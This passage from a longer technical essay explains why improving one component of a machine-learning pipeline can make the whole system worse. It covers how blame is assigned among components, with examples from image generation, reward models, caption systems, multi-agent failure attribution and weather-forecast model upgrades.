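The pattern extends beyond one autoencoder. In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models of two sizes on the latents of 13 published autoencoders. The more accurately an autoencoder reconstructed pixels, the worse the diffusion models' pictures tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.8. But the autoencoders differed in many other ways. Five were trained purely for reconstruction, while most of the others had extra training or components that help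 generation, which may account for much of the correlation.

As in the stereo experiment, the result depends on how one scores the upstream model. When Xu and colleagues measured the autoencoder's reconstruction quality by FID, which compares the reconstructed images as a set with the originals, they found almost no correlation with generation quality.

Xu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the spacing of the latents. Well-separated latents make accurate reconstruction easier because the decoder is less likely to confuse different images. However, a diffusion model seems to create new pictures partly by blending nearby training examples. If the latents lie far apart, a blend can fall into the empty space between them, where the decoder produces an unrealistic image. To test this, they blended each image's latent with that of a close neighbour, decoded the blends and measured the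 FID of the resulting images. This score correlated with generation FID at 0.85 for the smaller diffusion model and 0.89 for the larger one. The correlations support the explanation but do not prove that spacing causes the difference.

The size of the latent can cause a similar conflict. Hansen-Estruch, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation*, varied how many numbers the encoder used for each image. Doubling the count from 4,096 to 8,192 halved the reconstruction FID from 1.6 to 0.8. Generation was best at either 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on how the encoder divided up the image, and became worse above that. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of training a diffusion model on larger latents. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces*, also found that generation eventually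 declines as latents grow, which they attribute to how autoencoders handle fine detail.

A larger latent can hold more information about the image, so upstream error is an unlikely cause, and the two downstream errors are more likely. Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) report in *Reconstruction vs. Generation* that diffusion models need to be substantially larger and train for longer before larger latents give comparable results. A larger model reduces approximation error, and longer training reduces the part of estimation error that comes from incomplete optimisation. The harm may therefore last through one round of retraining but disappear if developers also use a larger downstream model and train it for longer.

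Large latents do not always make generated images worse. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the best images generated without an extra guidance technique came from an autoencoder with 196,608 numbers per image, 48 times as many as Stable Diffusion's. Its encoder was a model originally trained to recognise the content of images. How the encoder arranges information evidently matters as well as how much it keeps.

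The conflict also appears outside diffusion models. *Visual Generation Tuning* (2025) describes a generator that produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones. Placing less emphasis on reconstruction made the autoencoder less faithful but raised the generator's scores on two standard tests. Yet the more faithful autoencoder gave pictures with finer textures. The two tests therefore did not measure everything a viewer might value, and a different test of the final pictures could have favoured the more faithful autoencoder.

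### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A better model can also be worse for training another model. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. The language model learns from the reward model's output, although this is not a pipeline in the usual sense because that output is a training signal instead of an input.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model far more slowly than a much less accurate one. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on how widely they vary. Suppose a language model gives a good and a bad answer equally often. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 rank them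 correctly, as do scores of 1 and 0, but the variance of the first pair is 10,000 times smaller, so the language model learns more slowly from it.

This disadvantage depends on how developers use the scores. If they generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In training, a less accurate reward model may also lose its advantage over time, because the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

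*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tests a measure that accounts for which ranking mistakes do harm. In experiments with several small language models, this measure was more reliable than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model.

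## Which component is to blame for a wrong output

If correcting one component can make the whole system worse, it is hard to say which component is at fault for a wrong final output. Developers can apply at least three standards. Under the first-error standard, the fault lies with the earliest component whose output is wrong. Under the role standard, it lies with any component that fails at its assigned job by producing the wrong output for the input it received. Under the repair standard, it lies with the component whose correction would most improve the final output.

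For a single bug in conventional software, such as a wrong income figure in Kästner and colleagues' tax program, the standards usually identify the same component as the one to blame. A learned component has no specification, so the role standard has to be applied using a rough description of the component's job.

When one model compensates for another's errors, the standards for assigning blame can conflict even if each model's job is clear. Suppose the courier company's estimated driving times are ten minutes too short on average, but the shortfall varies by route. The arrival model is supposed to add the driving time to the departure time, but it has learned to add ten extra minutes on every route. On a route where the shortfall is only six minutes, its arrival estimate is four minutes too late.

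| Correction | Error in the arrival estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes late |
| Driving-time model predicts the true time | 10 minutes late |
| Arrival model stops adding ten minutes | 6 minutes early |
| Both | None |

Under the first-error standard, the driving-time model is at fault. Under the role standard, both models are at fault, since one predicts the wrong time and the other adds minutes that are not part of its role. Under the repair standard, neither is at fault on its own, because correcting only one of them makes the estimate worse.

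The repair standard also depends on what counts as a correction. If someone replaced the arrival model's output with the true arrival time, the error would disappear whatever the driving-time model did. The same is true of the last component in any chain, because its output is the final output.

The right standard depends on the purpose. A company in a dispute with the supplier of one component would probably argue from the role standard, while a team deciding what to work on next needs the repair standard. Under the role standard, a component can be at fault even when the final answer is right, as with the reader that departed from its role by answering from memory.

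### A captioning system with three components

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues applied the repair standard to a three-component system that writes captions for photographs. The system was one of the winners of a 2015 captioning competition.

The detector takes the photograph and lists words that might belong in the caption, each with a score. Its vocabulary is limited to the 1,000 most common words in the training captions, including verbs as well as nouns. The language model, a much simpler statistical model than today's, turns the words into sentences without access to the photograph and passes on the 500 it rates most likely. The reranker compares these sentences with the photograph and picks one. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018), a follow-up paper, reports that this choice depends on how well each sentence matches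 the image, how likely the language model rates it, and how long it is, among other things.

An image-captioning system gave one photograph the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph showed no blender. The detector listed "blender" with a score of 0.57. The language model generated the sentence but ranked it only 108th of 500, and the reranker moved it to first place.

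The first-error standard points only weakly to the detector. If the scores work as probabilities, about 43 of every 100 words with a score of 0.57 should be absent from the photograph, so one absent word doesn't show that the detector is faulty. The role standard points to all three components, because the detector listed an object that wasn't there, the language model wrote an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose a caption containing a word that the detector had scored low. But Kästner and colleagues remark that none of the top-scored sentences was particularly good, so the reranker had little to choose from.

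Applying the repair standard would require an experiment, and Nushi and colleagues describe none for this photograph. Deleting "blender" from the list might well have improved the caption, but so might a better language model or reranker. If each of these repairs worked on its own, the components would be equally to blame under the repair standard.

### When correcting the detector made a caption worse

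Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard. The system captioned it "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", which was wrong only about the computer. The researchers removed "computer" from the detector's list and set the score of every remaining word to 1.0. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear" on a keyboard, but the photograph showed no person.

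Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error. They say the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and so described a person instead. Kästner and colleagues are more cautious about the cause but suspect that the greater emphasis on "glasses" led to the error.

Their suspicion is reasonable, because the correction both removed a wrong word and raised the score of "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0. The wrong word may have had nothing to do with the new mistake. Running the system with each change separately would show which one caused it.

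The detector made the first error here, and it was not doing its job when it listed a computer. But under the repair standard, it is not the component to fix, at least while the other two components stay as they are.

### Repairing the captions of 1,000 photographs

Nushi and colleagues tested how often such fixes help, using 1,000 photographs and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers first rated the original captions. In other tasks, they corrected the output of one component. The researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and workers rated the new caption. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

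Each component needed a different kind of correction:

- **Detector:** workers added missing words and removed wrong ones, with separate tasks for objects (nouns) and activities (verbs).
- **Language model:** workers read sentences without seeing the photograph and marked those that were implausible or badly written, which the system then deleted.
- **Reranker:** workers saw the photograph with the ten best captions and picked up to three, and the most popular choice became the new caption.

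| Component fixes | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker, but in the experiment the better reranker helped more. The comparison slightly favored the reranker, because people who could see the photograph chose the final caption in that fix, whereas a corrected word list still had to pass through two imperfect models. The language-model fix was the weakest of the three because it could only delete bad sentences, not write good ones. Its 1.5-point gain probably understates what a better language model would achieve.

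Fixing the reranker alone could not help with 19.2% of the photographs, because most workers found no suitable caption among the ten it could choose from. With all three fixes, 86.9% of captions were satisfactory, more than the 80.8% of photographs that had a suitable caption to begin with, so the earlier fixes probably gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

Most of the detector's errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. Removing the wrong words raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while adding the missing ones raised it only to 58.5%. Objects also left more room for improvement than activities, since 44% of the objects on the detector's lists were right, compared with 80% of the activities.

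The activity fixes reduced the number of satisfactory captions by a net seven in 1,000, a drop small enough that it could be chance. But adding them to the object fixes also lowered the share of satisfactory captions, from 69.1% to 68.0%, and activity fixes alone lowered the raters' average score for language from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5. The researchers blame the language model, which sometimes could not form a sensible sentence from the corrected verbs and in one case wrote "A woman holding an office".

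### Whether the components had adapted to each other

The teddy bear example shows that a correct change to one component can make the final output worse. The cause is less certain. Nushi and colleagues suggest that components "tuned to suppress erroneous behavior" upstream may fail in new ways once the errors are gone. Such tuning would be compensation, but they offer it as an example of how the problem can arise and don't test it.

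The system's design only partly supports this explanation. The developers trained the three components separately, and the language model learned from human-written captions, so it had little opportunity to learn the detector's mistakes. The reranker is more likely to compensate for earlier errors. Kästner and colleagues speculate that it could learn to rank sentences containing "person" lower if such sentences often resulted from a bad interaction between the detector and the language model.

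Two other explanations don't require any component to have adapted. The low score for "glasses" may have hidden an existing weakness of the language model, which the correction then exposed. Or the corrected list may have been unlike the lists the system normally received, because the detector rarely gives every word a perfect score.

Each fix in the experiment fed a corrected component's output to downstream models that had not been retrained. Retraining the language model and the reranker on corrected word lists would help separate the explanations. If the harm disappeared, compensation or unfamiliar input would be the likely cause. If it persisted, the language model would probably be too weak to describe unusual scenes, whatever it was trained on.

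Nushi and colleagues also report that some fixes slightly worsened captions that had been satisfactory at first. Part of this decline may come from how they divided the photographs. Some captions that did well in a first round of ratings happened to get generous raters, and these would tend to score lower in a second round even if the captions had not changed.

### Dividing the credit between components

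Fixing the detector, the language model and the reranker separately gains 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while fixing all three together gains 29.1. No single component accounts for the extra 1.6 points. The joint gain rises relative to the sum when a caption improves only if two components are fixed together, and falls when either of two fixes would be enough. Both effects may be large and nearly cancel.

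The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint gain among components. One adds the fixes one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each component with the average reduction in error from its fix. In the courier example, correcting the driving-time model first increases the error by six minutes (from 4 to 10), while correcting it second reduces the error by six (from 6 to 0), so its credit is zero. The arrival model's contributions are −2 and +10, which gives it a credit of 4, the whole of the original error. Correcting the driving-time model still has an effect despite its zero credit, since it makes the estimate worse when done alone but is necessary for a perfect estimate once the arrival model is corrected.

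With three components there are six orders. Let *v* be the gain in percentage points from a set of fixes, and let D, L and R stand for the detector, the language model and the reranker. The detector's credit is

*v*(D)/3 + [*v*(DL) − *v*(L)]/6 + [*v*(DR) − *v*(R)]/6 + [*v*(DLR) − *v*(LR)]/3

The published table lists the gains for each component alone and for all three together, but not for the pairs DL, DR and LR. Nobody can calculate the credits without those pairwise gains.

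The missing figures could even change which component comes out on top. Subtracting the detector's credit from the reranker's leaves

[*v*(R) − *v*(D)]/2 + [*v*(LR) − *v*(DL)]/2 = 2.8 + [*v*(LR) − *v*(DL)]/2

Suppose fixing the language model and the reranker together gained 17.3 points, the sum of their separate gains. The detector would then deserve more credit than the reranker if fixing the detector and the language model together gained more than 22.9 points. This is possible, since Nushi and colleagues believe the language model kept the system from making full use of the corrected word lists.

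A complete Shapley calculation for three components needs results for eight combinations of fixes, including the one with no fixes. For the 18 models in Baidu's Apollo, it would need results for 262,144. Paying people to fix all three captioning components for 1,000 photographs cost up to $1,850.

The 2018 follow-up describes a cheaper analysis that trains decision trees to predict from the state of each component whether a caption will fail. A tree can show that captions tend to be bad when the detector is unsure, but not whether a better detector would improve them, because difficult photographs may confuse every component at once.

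### Sending feedback to the right component

Developers of language-model systems face the same problem when they improve components automatically. In TextGrad, a widely used method, a language model criticises the final output, and its written feedback passes back through the chain to revise each component's instructions. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this feedback can go wrong. It may become too vague before it reaches the component that caused the error. It may call for a downstream component to fix an upstream mistake. Or it may attribute a downstream mistake to an upstream component, which then changes even though it worked well.

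Correcting a downstream component for an upstream mistake can teach it to compensate for that mistake. If a retriever keeps finding the wrong passages, feedback on the final answers may lead the answering model to make up for the retriever's errors, even though the answering model used its input correctly.

TextResNet tries to prevent this by applying the role standard. Each component adds its contribution to a shared record instead of rewriting what it received, so its input remains visible. A language model then divides the feedback into a local part and an upstream part. For example, if the retrieved passages were right but the answer was wrong, only the answering model's instructions change. If the passages were wrong and the answer followed them, the feedback goes to the retriever and the answering model does not change. The method also counts how often each component receives local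 criticism and revises the most criticized components more often.

A five-component system that answers questions requiring several facts scored 46.23 when optimised with TextResNet, compared with 24.86 with TextGrad. The score, called F1, measures the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. TextGrad is a weak comparison because the system scored about 34 with no optimisation. DSPy, the best existing method, reached 44.90, only 1.3 points below TextResNet.

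Huang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one by one. Keeping the inputs visible raised the score from 24.86 to 32.15, and dividing the feedback raised it to 36.69. Routing the divided feedback added only one more point, and choosing components by their number of complaints added the last 8.5. Routing may matter more than its one-point gain suggests, since the complaint counts depend on dividing the feedback correctly. They added the parts in only one order, so their figures have the same limitation as the captioning table.

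TextResNet tested its attribution by shuffling the rewritten questions between examples, so that later components worked on questions unrelated to the expected answer. At the last component, the system correctly traced the error upstream in 96% of cases. A system that always blamed upstream components would score 100% on this test, though TextResNet did attribute more errors to the local component in the later stages of training. An unrelated question is also much easier to notice than a slightly wrong one.

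*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the repair standard. It trains a separate reward function for each component to score that component's outputs by how much they help the final result. To collect training data, the system runs as far as the component in question and produces two alternative outputs. It then runs the remaining components several times on each output and marks the one with the better average final score as preferred.

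The learned rewards picked the better of two outputs 78.0% of the time, averaged over five systems. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Judging a component's contribution by reading its output is evidently much harder than learning it from downstream results. Optimas improved on the best competing method by 11.9% on average. It scored 50.48 on the same five-component question-answering system, higher than TextResNet, but Optimas also requires training reward models and can change the components' weights.

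The rewards become outdated as the system changes, because the value of an upstream output depends on the model that uses it. Optimas therefore updates the rewards on a small batch of new data after each change. It also accepts a change only if the final score improves on held-out examples.

This safeguard can miss improvements when errors compensate for each other. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that their method reaches a point where no change to a single component would help, but changing two together still might. If the courier company could choose only between the old and corrected versions of its two models, the old pair would be such a point. Each correction alone makes the estimates worse, so a method that tests one change at a time would never move from the old pair to the perfect one.

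### Finding the step at which a group of agents failed

Blame is also difficult to assign among agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, often using tools or giving each other instructions. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. The best-known test, Who&When, has 184 logs in which human annotators marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

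This definition combines two of the standards by using the repair standard to decide which steps qualify and then picking the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run may contain several qualifying steps, and that choosing the earliest follows the benchmark's labelling rules. *DCFA* (2026) argues for focusing on decisive errors because they show developers where a repair would make the task succeed. Some other benchmarks require identifying every error in the log.

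*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a rival definition, which blames the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. The two definitions can disagree when later agents are able to correct earlier ones. Suppose a planner writes down the wrong year at step 3, and a checker that could have caught the mistake approves the answer and submits it at step 9. Correcting step 3 would have saved the run, so the planner made the decisive error under the other definition. But failure became inevitable only at step 9, so this definition blames the checker. It therefore assigns more blame to agents that are better placed to correct the mistakes of others.

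When the Who&When benchmark was released in 2025, the best method tested on it identified the step responsible for a failure only 14.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on short logs, averaging nine steps, and long logs, averaging 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
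|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These models identify the right step far more often than chance, but on long logs they are still wrong most of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, in which one log changes a score by 3.6 points, so small differences between the models mean little.

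Some models seem to contain more information about which step failed than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. It found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with at most 14.3% when they asked the model directly. The classifier was trained on labelled logs, so part of the gap may come from learning the annotators' habits. Training a whole model for the task also helps. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that its small specialist model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

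Low accuracy may also reflect unreliable labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In the other five, one agent had given a poor instruction and another had carried it out badly. GPT-5 identified the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

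Experts who work independently often disagree about what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One specialist might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code.

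In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at identifying the faulty step than earlier tests suggested. They compared six models' rankings of suspect steps with experts' votes. Five models did better than random ranking on every measure, and the sixth, o3-mini, did better on most. But agreeing with the experts doesn't prove a diagnosis is correct, because the experts, like the models, had only read the logs.

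### Testing the blame by running the repair

DoVer tests a diagnosis of a failed run by changing the step that a language model suspects is faulty. The system edits the instruction or plan at that step, and the agents continue from there. This fixed 18% of failed runs on one set of tasks and 28% on another. With different agents and school-level mathematics problems, it fixed 49%. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also found that quite different edits could each fix the same run, so there is often no single step to blame.

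Editing a step can fix a run even if the original step was not at fault. The edit may have given the agents advice they were never supposed to need, or the second attempt may have succeeded by luck. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue that researchers should also restart the run without the edit and check that it behaves as it did before.

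Their own test shows that even restoring a saved state exactly is harder than it sounds. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and let a fixed program continue. Although the saved copies were identical, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies left out the position of the random-number generator. Once they restored that as well, every continuation matched. None of the differences changed the final grade, so checking only the final result would have missed the problem.

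*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids uncertain labels by creating the failures deliberately. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserts an error, which has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. This makes the labels much more trustworthy, but it also selects simple cases, because each run would have succeeded without the inserted error and removing that error fixes it. In the courier example, two errors partly cancel and correcting either one makes the result worse, so neither could be labelled as the cause in this way.

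## What happens when the earlier model is replaced

Teams often start arguing about blame just after they install a better upstream model without retraining the downstream model, and the whole system gets worse. How badly the system performs depends on what changed upstream.

### Kinds of upstream change

| Change in the upstream model | Effect on an unchanged downstream model |
|---|---|
| Less random error | Helps, though the downstream model still gives the input too little weight |
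| Bias removed | The old correction becomes an error |
| Bias reversed | The old correction adds to the new bias |
| New kind of error | The downstream model has no correction for it |
| New format or confidence scale | The downstream model may misread even a more accurate input |

Reversing a bias can do more harm than removing it. In the worked temperature example, the upstream reports were two degrees too high, and the downstream rule 0.5(*u* − 2) had a mean squared error of 0.5. Suppose a new upstream model is just as noisy but reads one degree too low. The upstream error falls from 5 to 2 because the bias is smaller. But if the downstream rule is unchanged, its error rises to 2.75, compared with 1.5 if the new model had no bias.

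Changing the format of an upstream model's output can do harm even if the model's mistakes stay the same. When Ma and colleagues reversed the order of a speech recogniser's guesses, they lost nearly all the benefit of correction. Changing the confidence scores carries a similar risk. Suppose a downstream program accepts only labels with confidence above 0.9, and the old model reported 0.95 for labels that were right 80% of the time. If a new model gives the same labels with a more accurate confidence of 0.8, the program will reject them all.

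### Why a reliability figure belongs to a pair

Suppose the new upstream model in the temperature example has no bias but as much noise as the old one, and the team also trains a new rule on the new model's output. Running the old and new rules with each upstream model gives four mean squared errors.

| Downstream rule | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old model | 0.5 | 1.5 |
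| Trained on the new model | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each rule has an error of 0.5 with one upstream model and 1.5 with the other, so describing the old rule as "accurate to 0.5" is incomplete without naming the upstream model that supplied its input. The upstream models' own errors (5 and 1) are not enough to determine the rule's error.

*Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a machine-learned weather model trained on a reanalysis called ERA5. On ERA5 data, one version of MOSAIC beat a leading physics-based system in 99.5% of 190 comparisons, which covered 19 quantities at several lead times. On data from an operational forecasting system, the same version won only 58.4% of them. A version trained with an extra noise-removal task dropped less, from 100% to 86.8%, so the size of the drop also depends on how developers train the downstream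 model.

### The American weather model of 2001

*The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, by Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll, describes how the US weather service measured a frozen pair before an upgrade went live. The service had introduced new MOS equations in May 2000. The equations for the medium-range model drew on its forecasts from April 1997 to March 2000 and on forecasts for every fifth day from 1992 to 1996.

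The weather model had changed repeatedly during those years, and the developers expected more changes. They smoothed the model's output before using it and added local climate statistics, so that the equations would depend less on any one version. However, they kept some inputs that were sensitive to model changes, such as the forecast temperature two metres above the ground.

In spring 2001 the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), which ran the weather model, prepared a new version that treated clouds and hurricanes differently. NCEP ran it alongside the old one, and Erickson and colleagues applied the existing MOS equations to both. They compared the resulting forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature at about 330 sites.

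| Period tested | Snow error in the new model | Change in the bias of MOS temperatures | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | Present | About 2°F cooler | Worse |
| February 2001, rerun later | Fixed | From 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cool | Slightly better overall |
| 14 April to 15 May 2001 | Fixed | Cooler | Somewhat worse |

The March test showed no deterioration in the downstream forecasts of rain probability or cloud cover, so the problem seemed confined to temperature. When NCEP's modellers heard about the cooling in the test, they looked for a cause and found an error in how the new version of the upstream model calculated the reflectivity of snow. They fixed it on 14 April.

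The fix didn't remove the whole shift. The February rerun was slightly more accurate than the old pair, probably because the old pair had been 1°F too warm and the new one was only 0.5°F too cool. Results were worse in Alaska, where forecasts were 1.5°F too cool and less accurate beyond five days. The spring test gave further evidence that temperature forecasts would get worse.

NCEP put the new version into service on 16 May anyway. It no longer produced false alarms of tropical storms, and it predicted the circulation of the tropics and the summer hemisphere better. Erickson and colleagues write that removing the false alarms "outweighed the bias concern". The decision was reasonable, since a temperature bias is much easier to correct downstream than a false hurricane forecast.

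### Failed compensation and the new model's own faults

If the upstream model is replaced and the downstream model is left unchanged, the final forecasts can become too cold, either because the new upstream model is too cold or because the downstream model still subtracts a warm bias that only the old one had. The snow error came from the new weather model itself, so it would have affected anyone who used that model's temperatures, with or without model output statistics (MOS).

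The remaining shift probably came from both the outdated correction and the new model's own bias. Near the ground, the old weather model had been too warm over parts of North America, and the new one was substantially too cool. Suppose the equations fully cancelled the bias of a weather model that was 2°F too warm, and its replacement is 1°F too cool. If the equations pass on the whole change, the final forecasts will be 3°F too cool, with 2°F coming from the outdated correction and 1°F from the new model's own bias. Erickson and colleagues don't give the figures needed to split the 2001 shift this way.

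Retraining alone would not separate the causes, because the new equations would both drop the old correction and cancel the new cool bias. Separating them also requires comparing the upstream model's own output with observations.

### Long training records and a simple correction

Erickson and colleagues then asked whether their training data had mixed too many versions of the weather model. They derived two more sets of warm-season equations and ran them, along with the existing set, on the new model's output for the spring test period. The existing equations, trained on data from 1992 to 1999, were the most accurate. Equations trained on 1997 to 2000 were almost as accurate, and equations trained only on 1999 and 2000 were the least accurate. None of the three sets was as accurate on the new model's output as the existing equations were on the old model's.

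The data from 1999 and 2000 were the most uniform because they came after a major change to the weather model in 1998. A uniform record lets MOS fit one version's bias closely, which hurts when the next version has a different bias. But the uniform record was also the shortest, and a short record makes the fitted coefficients less certain. The test can't separate these two effects, so it supports using long, mixed records but doesn't show that the mixing itself helped.

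The developers also tried removing the weather model's bias before its output reached the equations. The new model's temperatures started out almost the same as the old model's but were cooler within 24 hours, and the gap then stayed fairly steady. One day's error could therefore serve as an estimate of the bias:

corrected forecast = today's forecast − (yesterday's forecast for now − the temperature now)

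If yesterday's run predicted 10°C for this morning at some point on the map and the temperature there is 11.5°C, the method adds 1.5 degrees to all of today's forecasts for that point. The developers applied this correction to temperatures at four levels of the atmosphere and fitted new equations to the corrected values, using forecasts from 1997 to 2000. Because the correction removes each version's recent bias from the input, the equations don't have to correct as much for the bias of any one version.

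For maximum temperatures in the spring test, the method reduced the cool bias by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest lead time. At most lead times the forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of the old pair. They were also more accurate than forecasts from control equations trained on the same years without the correction. The forecasts remained accurate and nearly unbiased from mid-May to the end of August.

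The correction helped less at longer lead times. An error in a one-day forecast may not match the bias a week ahead, and random errors grow with time until they far exceed the bias. A single day's error also contains random error, which the method adds to the input. The developers had to leave out the two-metre temperature, one of their best inputs, because the archive lacked its starting values. The method still worked, which suggests that much of the harm came from a simple shift in temperature.

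### Machine-learned weather models fed by an upgraded system

A similar problem arose in 2026 at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) combines observations with a short forecast to produce the analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Machine-learned weather models start from this analysis, so they depend on the IFS.

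Developers generally train these models on about 40 years of ERA5, which ECMWF produced with a 2016 version of the IFS. They then fine-tune some models on more recent analyses from the operational system. This reduces the mismatch between ERA5 and the input the models receive in daily use.

In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS to Cycle 50r1. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes the new ocean and sea-ice models and the closer link between ocean and atmosphere in the analysis. Before the launch, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry tested the upgrade's effect on five machine-learned models (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026). They ran two months of forecasts from the old analysis and again from the new one, without changing the models.

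The IFS's own forecasts improved, but none of the five models benefited overall. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as well as before. GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS version 1.1, the three models with a fine-tuning stage, became worse. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is key to the best possible forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from.

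This is the closest recent parallel to the 2001 case, and it fits the idea of learned compensation. Fine-tuning had fitted three of the models to the old analysis, including any biases it had, and those adjustments did not suit the new one. For example, GraphCast's six-day forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, which raised its error there. An outdated correction could cause this shift, but so could unfamiliar sea-ice conditions, which Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and the five models differ in more than their fine-tuning.

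For the upper atmosphere, the researchers scored each set of forecasts against the analysis that had supplied its starting point, so the scoring changed along with the input. For conditions near the ground, they scored the forecasts against weather station measurements. The pattern there was similar but more variable, and AIFS tended to improve at longer lead times.

The same trade-off appears in AIFS-SUBS, another ECMWF model, which forecasts several weeks ahead. Its developers fine-tuned it on operational analyses because its forecasts would start from them in operation. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) states that this "ties its skill to the initialisation source", so the developers also trained a companion model on ERA5 alone.

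ECMWF retrained AIFS for the upgrade, adding five months of prototype data from the new system to the final stage of training. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version did better than the old one when both started from the new analysis. However, its errors in Arctic temperatures near the ground were up to about 30% larger than those of the old version started from the old analysis.

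That comparison is between a retrained pair and the old matched pair, and the loss of accuracy in the Arctic persisted after retraining. It may not be permanent, since Chantry and colleagues found signs that more data from the new system, covering more of the year, would help. The loss was also less evident when they scored the forecasts against observations. Some of the other small losses in accuracy came from a deliberate choice to produce less smooth forecasts, not from the change of input.

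### Rain from a change in soil moisture

An upstream change can also expose an existing fault in the downstream model. AIFS began operational service in February 2025 with soil moisture among its new variables. It then started to predict rain far from any weather system. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists recurring cases in the English Fens and southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually one or two millimetres a day but could reach 25.

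Pinnington (2026) gives two causes in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*. A new version of the IFS had changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions, and AIFS had learned an unphysical relationship between soil moisture and rainfall. Rain makes soil wet, so the two often occur together in the training data, but a model that treats wet soil as a strong sign of coming rain will forecast rain incorrectly when soil moisture changes for another reason.

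The upstream model was also at fault. ECMWF (2025) reported a problem with soil moisture in the IFS and an emergency fix on 14 May 2025. The AIFS team then retrained its model with soil moisture counting a hundredth as much in the training score, and the false rain disappeared without a loss of skill. In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) also justify the low weight by the mismatch between soil moisture in ERA5 and in the operational analyses.

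AIFS depended on soil moisture values staying within the pattern it had learned in training, and the upgrade changed that pattern. Nothing suggests that AIFS had been cancelling an error in the old values.

### New errors in a more accurate model

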